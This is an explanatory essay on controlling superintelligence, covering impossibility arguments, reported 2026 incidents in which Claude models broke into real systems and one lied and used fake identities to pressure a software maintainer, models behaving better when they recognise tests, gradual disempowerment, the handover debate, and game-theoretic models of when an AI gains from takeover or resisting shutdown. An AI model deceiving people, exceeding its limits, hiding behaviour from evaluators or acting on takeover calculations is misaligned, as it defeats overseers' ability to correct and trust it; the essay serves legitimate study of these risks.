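The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

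Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists. For any program, we could write a second program that runs the first where it can do no damage, then does something harmful if the first one stops. The second program causes harm if and only if the first one stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore predict whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence would need such a checker, because a superintelligence could in principle run any program.

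The theorem is correct, but its practical consequences are limited. It rules out a test that works for every possible program, and a developer needs to know only about the program in front of her. A program that prints one word and stops is easy to prove harmless. Engineers have proved much more useful things, for instance that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. Despite the theorem, a cautious developer could refuse to run any program that her checker could not prove safe, though she would reject some harmless ones.

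The theorem applies equally to weak and strong programs. No checker can sort every possible spreadsheet macro into harmful and harmless, yet people control spreadsheets. A superintelligence would be hard to check mostly for practical reasons. Its behaviour would come from a vast number of learned numbers instead of readable instructions, and a proof of safety would need a mathematical definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues think it may be impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every case.

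### Yampolskiy's broader argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully predict, explain or verify the behaviour of a mind much more capable than theirs, and that control would require all three. He found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved, and he thinks developers should have to provide one before building something that could end civilisation.

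Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under the strictest control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible car waits until it can pull over safely. A car with a better understanding of the passenger guesses that he needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. At the other extreme, the car takes him to the gym without being asked, because exercise would do him good. Each step makes the car better at looking after him and leaves him with less control. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have complete safety and complete control together.

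The trade-off is real, but his conclusion depends on a strict standard for control. Many of the limits he cites concern perfect knowledge or worst-case guarantees, and people control aircraft and power stations without either. The lack of a proof that control is possible also doesn't show that it is impossible. The best defense of his view is that people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. Even small annual risks matter because coexistence has to last. If the chance of permanently losing control were 1% a year, people would have only about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. At 0.1% a year, they would have about a 90% chance.

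### Warnings about current methods

Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods. It argues that AI will not stop at human level, will very likely pursue goals, and will very likely pursue the wrong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on control being impossible in principle.

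The first step in MIRI's argument has the best evidence. MIRI notes that AlphaGo Zero, an AI that plays the board game Go, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without learning from human games. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The claim that an AI would learn the wrong goals is harder to establish. There are good reasons to expect some mismatch between what developers intend and what an AI learns, but how large it would be, and whether it would be fatal, is a matter of judgement. If developers found much better methods, MIRI's conclusion would no longer follow.

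The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Opening a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the important decisions on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would still be very high if they did.

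A few days later, he told the interviewer Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if nobody slows down. If nearly all the short-term danger comes from superintelligence, these figures imply that he puts the chance of avoiding takeover in the year it arrives at roughly 70%. This calculation is rough because he offered the 10% as an order of magnitude.

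Christiano mainly worries that training rewards an AI for high scores, which it can earn without wanting to help anyone. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

Christiano's numbers are personal judgements rather than experimental results. They carry some weight because he knows the technical work well and has led safety research at OpenAI and in the US government. But LeCun, who also knows the field well, says he has "zero concerns". They disagree partly about speed. Christiano thinks superintelligence could be a year away, whereas LeCun thinks today's AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software.

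### How today's models behave

LeCun blames careless engineering for the AI break-ins of 2026, including the one at Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and escaped because the supposedly closed test environments were badly designed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Better engineering would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt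 to conceal anything in these cases.

Engineering is harder to blame for what a Claude model did in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, while trying to complete a task, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. According to Field, Christiano said in Toronto that when a person got in its way, the model lied about what it had done and used fake identities to put social pressure on the project's maintainer. Nobody had asked it to do that. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

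The institute then replayed the situation and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Teaching a model what people value may therefore not be enough to make it act on those values. The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, so it does not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. The institute reported no lasting harm.

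Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. Training may have improved their conduct, or they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see violations in only 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the real rate. Good results therefore become weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests.

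### From today's models to a superintelligence

These assessments show that some current models, under some conditions, break limits their developers set and deceive people who get in their way. The assessments do not show a loss of control, because in each case people discovered what had happened and could still shut down or retrain the model.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. Nobody can calculate this gap, because neither side has an agreed unit. A growing gap does not prove that control has failed, since the original safety margin may have been large. They also argue that each step from a local failure to a permanent disaster needs its own evidence.

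For a superintelligence, two of those steps are especially important. One is that AI would still tend to break limits as it became more capable. Current evidence is mixed, because nobody can tell how much of the newer models' improvement is real. Better training might remove the tendency or teach models to hide it.

The other is that a superintelligence that wanted to resist would succeed. No experiment can test this directly, but it follows more easily from the definition of superintelligence. Something better than the best people at hacking, persuasion and strategy would probably find weaknesses in any restriction those people designed. It could still fail if people acted before it had access to enough computers, money or machinery, so an AI caught early is much easier to stop than one already running in thousands of places.

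LeCun's comparison with a boss and a talented staff is least convincing here. Managers do control people cleverer than themselves, but they have help from courts, police, auditors and rival employees. Each employee is also only a little cleverer than the manager and usually needs colleagues to do much damage. A superintelligence could be cleverer than all of those people together and could run many copies of itself.

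Whether people can safely use AI to help control AI depends largely on whether checking an answer is easier than finding it. In mathematics it usually is, because a simple program can verify a proof that no person could have discovered. A proposed method for aligning a superintelligence might not come with a proof, and people would then have to judge it by arguments and test results from systems they did not yet have reason to trust. Under Christiano's plan, they would do this during an intelligence explosion, when they would have the least time.

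## Could people lose their say without a fight?

People could lose their influence over the future even if no AI resisted a shutdown. Companies, governments and households might each hand work and decisions to AI because it handled them better, until nobody could take the decisions back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a serious danger even if AI improves gradually and never plots to gain power.

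Kulveit and colleagues argue that today's institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Economies, states and cultures also need people's labour and thought, so a government or company that treats people badly enough weakens itself. They suspect that this dependence protects people more than deliberate steering does, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI replaces people's work, the dependence ends, and votes, strikes and boycotts also become much less effective.

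### The economy

A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic but somebody still has to know what to calculate, whereas AI could eventually do both.

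Employers would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. A firm whose staff check every decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Employers must also pay taxes on wages, follow safety rules and meet legal minimums for their workers, while few such rules apply to AI. People may also stop training for jobs that AI seems likely to take, which leaves fewer people able to do them.

Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

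People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People could then spend twice as much as before, but if land goes to buyers in proportion to their spending, they would get only a fifth of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for so much land, energy and raw material that people can't afford necessities, even if entertainment is cheap.

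### The state

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A country that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. In states funded mainly by oil, rulers can do without most taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so ordinary citizens have less influence over them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position.

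Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, but it already had strong democratic institutions, and its government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. AI could remove that need as well. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. A dictator with automated weapons would depend less on their willingness to shoot, and AI surveillance might allow the government to break up a protest before it began.

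Most of this could happen without looking sinister. Crime and corruption might fall, public services might improve, and elections might continue. But ministers would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant.

### Culture

Beliefs, customs and stories have so far needed people to spread them. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, often spread because they help the communities that adopt them. Harmful ones spread too, but an ideology that destroys its followers eventually has no one left to spread it. If AI writes, recommends and even reads much of what circulates, ideas could spread without benefiting any human community, and this limit on harmful ones would disappear.

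Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies will now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it has persisted partly because machines reproduce it easily.

They compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative, because nobody has a good measure of how well a culture serves people.

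### How each failure feeds the others

Institutions often correct one another, as when a state regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread a failure from one institution to another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public attitudes.

Fixing a weakness in one area can also create one in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Officials could protect culture by regulating what AI publishes, but they would then have more power over what voters read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would also give more influence over it to any AI-made media that persuaded them.

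### Ownership, votes, laws and loyal assistants

People might not need jobs if they owned shares in AI companies, because they would receive dividends however few people worked. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, though, which suggests that ownership can preserve wealth better than it preserves influence. Ownership also protects only people who own something, and only while courts and police enforce their claims.

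Voters could elect a government that promised to keep people in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less once a state loses little by ignoring voters. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since most of them no longer work, yet they receive a large share of public spending in many democracies, partly because they vote. So a group can keep political power after its labour stops mattering, at least in a state that still depends on the group's children and on other workers who expect to grow old.

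If a law required a person to approve every important decision, an official with 200 AI decisions to approve in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. Countries that enforced such a law strictly might also fall behind countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to work only if many countries adopt them.

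Finally, giving each person an AI assistant loyal to her alone and clever enough to protect her interests would not be enough by itself, because people's interests conflict. If a hundred companies ask their assistants whether to replace their staff, each assistant may correctly answer that the company will go bankrupt otherwise. All hundred then dismiss their workers, who were also their customers. Assistants might instead help people reach agreements they could not reach alone, and Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates and bargaining tools among the remedies worth developing.

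Other critics question the starting point or the pace. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that civilisation may have stopped organising itself around human flourishing long before AI. If so, people have less to lose, but also fewer means of defending themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption that AI will advance without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment, for example, might cause enough unrest to halt automation. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a talk Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave at Harvard in October 2026. He said that people who expect AI to sideline humans would once have predicted far more unemployment from today's systems than there is. That is some evidence for a slower process, though jobs could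 hold up for years and then disappear quickly.

The disagreement is mainly about whether people's rights depend on their usefulness or on habits and institutions that could outlast it. History can't settle this, because every state so far has needed people.

### The November 2026 dispute

Some people in the AI industry expect humanity to give up its say deliberately. Ball calls this belief the "silent consensus" because many of his colleagues think the handover is inevitable, though they don't necessarily think it is good. He rejects the belief in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on his lecture. Critics often call support for such a handover "handoverism".

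In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who said some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also included earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decided less well. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

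Leaders of rival companies had publicly taken the opposite position, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He opposed letting AI govern society but had a more mixed view of giving it more independence in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where doing so could save many lives. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human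 control without building their products any differently. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his distinction, because they concern particular kinds of work. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is an awkward exception, because it imagined an economy where AI systems hand out resources according to what they think they should reward in people. He offered this tentatively, as one possibility, and suggested that human values could supply the rules, but AI systems would still be deciding who gets what, which is a large part of governing.

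Outside observers disagreed about the denial. In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's previous public statements and thought the Axios report uncharitable. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), Connor Williams argued that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. He cited an estimate, based on one writer's impression rather than a survey, that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. All the companies also had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week earlier, and its rivals could gain from appearing to be on humanity's side.

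Amodei's distinction is much clearer for a car than for a government. Approving a benefit claim, inspecting a factory, setting bail and drafting a clause of a law are all tasks. An AI that did all of them for a whole country would in practice be governing it, even though nobody had decided that it should. The distinction protects self-government only while people can notice mistakes, take tasks back and still know how to do them. Otherwise, a series of sensible delegations could lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

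### The case for handing over

The simplest argument for letting AI decide is that worse decisions kill people. If AI drivers caused a tenth as many deaths as human ones, a country with 10,000 road deaths a year could prevent about 9,000 of them by banning human drivers. Mills reports that supporters apply the same reasoning to disease and disasters. They consider it irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to let AI decide once it can demonstrably prevent these harms better than any person can.

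Another argument is that people already fail to get the future they want. The Polish economist Jakub Growiec points out that most individuals avoid danger while humanity as a whole takes enormous risks. Many people tell pollsters that they fear AI, for example, yet companies keep building it because each expects a rival to build it if they don't. Growiec blames failures of coordination, in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off. An AI with authority over all sides could enforce agreements they can't enforce themselves. If it commanded every army, it could also prevent wars that neither side wanted.

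Growiec proposes judging a future under AI rule by what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster, an idea he takes from Yudkowsky. This covers whatever people truly want for everyone, including future generations, as long as it does not come at somebody else's expense. He thinks civilisation has already moved in that direction, since life expectancy, safety, average income and access to information are at or near record levels. On this view, a good AI ruler would continue that progress without the wars, waste and accidents.

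He doubts that anyone could write the whole standard down, because people discover new wishes as technology gives them new options. A good AI ruler would therefore have to keep learning what people wanted. He also expects humanity to want to control its surroundings as much as possible and to be subordinate to nobody, so an AI ruler that took this wish seriously would have a reason to stop ruling.

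### The case against

In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a conversation with an AI developer. He told her that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. Teslo objects that even in the optimistic version, people would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She can't see what democracy would mean under AI rule, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Growiec also worries about consent, because he expects a handful of company heads or politicians to launch a superintelligence on everyone's behalf without asking.

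Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks how they could ever establish that. A trial period would not necessarily help. Suppose people are 90% sure that an AI is benevolent and give it power for ten years. Both a benevolent AI and a selfish one waiting for the trial to end would behave well. After ten good years people would still be only 90% sure, and giving the AI power permanently would carry a one in ten chance of a mistake they could never correct. When voters misjudge a politician, by contrast, they can usually vote them out at the next election.

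Some people would object even to a ruler that never made a mistake. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares the economy in Amodei's essay to a family in which the AIs are parents who provide for human children and decide how to reward or punish them. Most parents expect their children to run their own lives one day, but these children never would. If self-government is valuable in itself, people could reasonably accept somewhat worse decisions to keep it.

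How much people would lose depends on how much influence they have now. Fondacaro (2026) argues in *Would I Press the AI Button?* that fear of falling behind AI reflects the perspective of people at the top, since most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do. That is a fair reply to a mathematician who minds that a machine has overtaken him, but a weaker one to voters, because even those who know nothing about central banking can help remove the government that appoints the bankers.

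There may also be few alternatives to a handover. Mowshowitz opposes one, but he thinks every other plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most companies agree that a handover is a poor solution but have no better one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful and proposes using AI to monitor other AI so that people stay in control, but he also thinks the current path leads to a quick loss of control. If Mowshowitz is right, the benefits of good AI government do not settle the matter, because people could still choose not to build superintelligence.

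### Which grade each arrangement would reach

| Arrangement | Highest grade it could reach | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate tasks and can take them back | A say | They lose the skill or power to take tasks back |
| Relative disempowerment | Gain | AI outbids people for land, energy and materials |
| Absolute disempowerment | Survival | Food or shelter becomes unaffordable |
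| Permanent rule by a benevolent AI | Gain | Its values turn out to be wrong |
| An AI that only prevents wars, with people governing the rest | A say in most matters | It extends its own powers |

A benevolent AI ruler might consult everyone and nearly always do what they asked. That would still fall short of the fourth grade, because people would have influence only as long as the AI chose to listen. The gains under relative disempowerment would be less secure than those under a benevolent ruler, who would at least intend people to prosper. In an economy that no longer depended on them, people might stay comfortable only as long as supporting them cost little.

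## Why might humans and AI fight when both would gain from peace?

Humans and an AI that wanted different things would not have to fight. Governments with opposed interests usually stay at peace, because a war would destroy part of what they are competing for. Dividing the land or money peacefully could leave both with more. So when two rational parties go to war, something must have stopped them from making a deal that both would have preferred.

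### The bargaining model of war

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the standard account of why two sides might fight when both would gain from peace. In his simplest example, two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight for the whole sum, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each person, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

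In economics, a party's disagreement point is what it ends up with if bargaining fails. A stronger party has a better disagreement point and can demand more, but some deals still leave both sides better off than fighting. If two people are fighting over $100, fighting costs each of them $20, and one has a 70% chance of winning, then the fight is worth $50 to her and $10 to her opponent. Both do better with any split that gives her between $50 and $90. That range is $40 wide, equal to the total cost of the fight, and it would be just as wide if the odds were even.

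This assumes that the parties can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, because they can add money to the deal, make concessions on other matters or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars between families. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even when the thing in dispute looks indivisible, the real problem is that the parties can't trust each other to keep a deal.

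Fearon accepts that leaders sometimes start wars irrationally, or because other people will suffer the consequences. But if both sides are rational and consider everything they would lose by fighting, he finds only two convincing reasons for them to fight: hidden information and a commitment problem.

Hidden information can lead to a fight because each side's demands depend on how likely it thinks it is to win. If both people in the example were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and proving one's strength can reduce it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed that Japan would not dare to attack, and refused to make real concessions. Japanese leaders knew much more about both armies. They couldn't simply announce what they knew, because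 the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI that had found a way into military networks would have the same difficulty, since a demonstration would show engineers which vulnerability to fix.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so its opponent may prefer to fight while it can still win.

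Suppose humans and an AI have to divide a prize of 100 in each of two periods. If they fight a war in the first period, the winner takes both prizes, 200 in total, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. Humans would win that war with probability 0.8. But the AI is improving quickly, and humans would win a war in the second period with probability 0.1.

Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10, or 150, to humans. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize of 100 in the first period. In the second period, the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10, or 80, from fighting, so it will concede no more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to humans, so they do better by fighting now.

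| Outcome | Humans | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Peace without a binding promise | at most 120 | at least 80 | 200 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 155 | 155 | 45 | 200 |

A binding promise by the AI to give humans 155 in total would leave both sides better off than war. Only 100 is available in the first period, so the AI would have to hand over at least 55 in the second, but by then it would concede no more than 20. A bank can lend to someone who will be rich later because a court will make the borrower repay, but no court could collect from an AI that had become stronger than the governments behind the courts.

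The result depends on how far humans' chance of winning falls. If it later fell only to 0.4, the AI would concede up to 50, and peace could be worth as much to humans as war. A more destructive war would also make peace easier. If war cost each side 30, fighting now would be worth 130 to humans, and peace would be worth up to 140.

For humans, "war" might mean only switching the AI off while they still could. That would still waste whatever the AI would have produced, and it would give the AI a reason to act first. The AI would lose less by hiding how fast it was improving. If humans expected their chances to stay at 0.8, they could accept a peaceful split in both periods and would have no need to fight. The commitment problem therefore also gives the AI a reason to create an information problem.

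### Why humans and AI are a hard case

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI and concludes that both causes of war are especially likely.

Armies judge each other by past wars, familiar weapons and known budgets, none of which would help much in judging an AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war, and biological weapons are useless against software. Developers cannot read an AI's plans from its inner workings, and an AI that behaves predictably in tests may act unexpectedly in a new situation.

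Uncertainty alone would not cause a war if both sides made the same estimate of each side's chance of winning. Goldstein expects their estimates to differ, because humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. He also expects many people to assume that AI will always be docile. Someone who puts humanity's chance of victory at 100% will see no reason to offer the AI anything.

Unlike generals facing an enemy, developers can run copies of an AI through thousands of staged situations and watch what it does. This could settle many disagreements about the AI's abilities, but it helps less if the AI recognises the tests, as newer Claude models increasingly seem to.

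Goldstein's argument about shifts in power is stronger. AI improves as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may eventually improve itself. Countries usually gain strength over decades, whereas AI can improve a great deal within a year. Speed matters because rational parties can often adjust their bargains to a gradual change. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent a sudden shift in power.

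Some bargains would also change the balance of power, which makes compromise much harder than it is with money. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can ask for more. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker and may have to accept worse terms next time.

Goldstein adds a reason such a war might escalate. The American economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies can limit a war without talking if there is an obvious place to stop, such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits work best when each side can retaliate in the same way. An army may spare its enemy's cities to protect its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect, and the data centres it runs on may be in human cities.

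In these arguments, humans are one party and AI is another. Goldstein thinks AIs could act together without a government of their own, for example by pooling money in digital currencies or joining a civil war inside an existing state. Humans might be more divided than AIs. A government losing to a rival could offer an AI computers and protection in exchange for help, which would improve the AI's chances in a conflict and weaken any threat humans could make together.

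Goldstein limits his analysis to AI of roughly human power, because a much weaker AI could not threaten anyone and a much stronger one would have little to fear from fighting. Models of bargaining, he writes, "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". His argument therefore applies mainly to the period before superintelligence. But if people expect a superintelligence to follow, they have to plan for the largest possible shift in power. In the two-period example, an AI that was certain to win the later war without losing anything would concede nothing, and peace would be worth at most 100 to humans.

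Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast those abilities grow, and giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. Limiting growth deals with the commitment problem directly, but a border doesn't, because an AI could keep getting stronger behind it.

### When would an AI gain from taking over?

Saklakov (2026) derives a simple condition for peace in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In the model, an AI earns a reward *r* at every step while it runs, and people shut it down with probability *p* at each step. Instead of cooperating, it can take over, which means a one-off loss *C* but lets it run forever without the risk of shutdown. It values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now.

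Cooperating is then worth *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)) to the AI, and taking over is worth γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*, where *C* is the cost of the takeover. The AI's net gain from confrontation is the second value minus the first. If *r* is 1, γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore gains from a takeover if *C* is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward.

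Saklakov proves that trust and cooperation can form an equilibrium, where neither side would do better by changing its choice alone, only if the AI's net gain from attacking is negative. Otherwise the AI loses nothing by attacking, and people who know this will try to shut it down first. He concludes that an AI with enough ability and patience will confront people by default unless they align it well or constrain it.

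The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The table uses the numbers above, sets the cost of a takeover at 10, and varies the other assumptions. It assumes a failed attempt leaves the AI with no further reward.

| Assumptions | AI's net gain from takeover |
|---|---|
| Saklakov's model | +38.75 |
| A takeover succeeds only half the time | −10.75 |
| People never shut the AI down | −11 |
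| People never shut the AI down, but taking over raises its reward by 20% | +8.8 |

Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, which is close to assuming that the AI is superintelligent. If the AI had roughly human power, the risk of failure could be enough to keep the peace. With a cost of 10, the AI gains from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 61%.

He also keeps the risk of shutdown fixed. But if people trust the AI, they will shut it down less often, and it will have less reason to take over. With no risk of shutdown, the AI's net gain from a takeover is −*C* − *r*, which is negative even if the AI cares nothing for people. Peace with a misaligned AI is therefore possible in the model, but people would have to give up the power to switch it off. This result assumes that a takeover brings the AI nothing except safety. An AI that wanted more computers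 or energy could gain from a takeover even if nobody threatened it.

The most important thing Saklakov's condition leaves out is bargaining. An AI that expected to gain 10 from a takeover might still prefer peace if people credibly offered it 11. Fearon criticised earlier theories of war for the same mistake. They assumed that two sides would fight if they stood to gain from it, and ignored deals that might benefit them more. Saklakov's condition describes an AI well if people can only trust it or shut it down, but peace is possible in more cases once the two sides can make credible deals.

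### Contracts and property for AIs

The law might be able to make such deals credible. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Companies already have these rights without being human. AIs would not need the right to vote.

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner has a strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI with its own goals can foresee this, and if it resists, the law will support the owner. Threats of punishment do little to deter it, since it already expects people to delete or reprogram it.

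Salib and Goldstein model the result as a game in which each side chooses once whether to attack or ignore the other. The numbers they assign to the outcomes are illustrative, and only the order of those numbers matters.

| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore the AI** | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to strike first is enough to keep either side from trusting a promise of peace, even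 if neither is growing stronger.

A legal right not to be harmed could bring peace between humans and an AI, but the peace would be fragile. Suppose the law forbids people to delete or reprogram an AI but still lets them make it work for them. In one version of the game, humans then get 3,500 and an obedient AI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it could expect from rebelling. But if attacking a passive opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that total works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Each protection also requires humans to give something up, so an AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep the protection in place.

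Trade is different because both sides gain from it. People might give an AI computing time for its own projects in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A single contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since the victim of a breach would not survive to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on billions of ordinary bargains, each small enough for a court to enforce, which together make peace worth more than victory.

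Suppose trade adds 300 a year for ten years to the 3,000 each side already gets from peace. Peace is then worth 6,000 to each side, while a surprise attack still brings only 5,000, so neither side now wants to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. In this example, trade makes a stable peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and each side still needs some reason to trust the other.

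Rights would also make punishment useful. A court can fine an AI that owns property, and an AI that is free to pursue some of its goals could lose that freedom.

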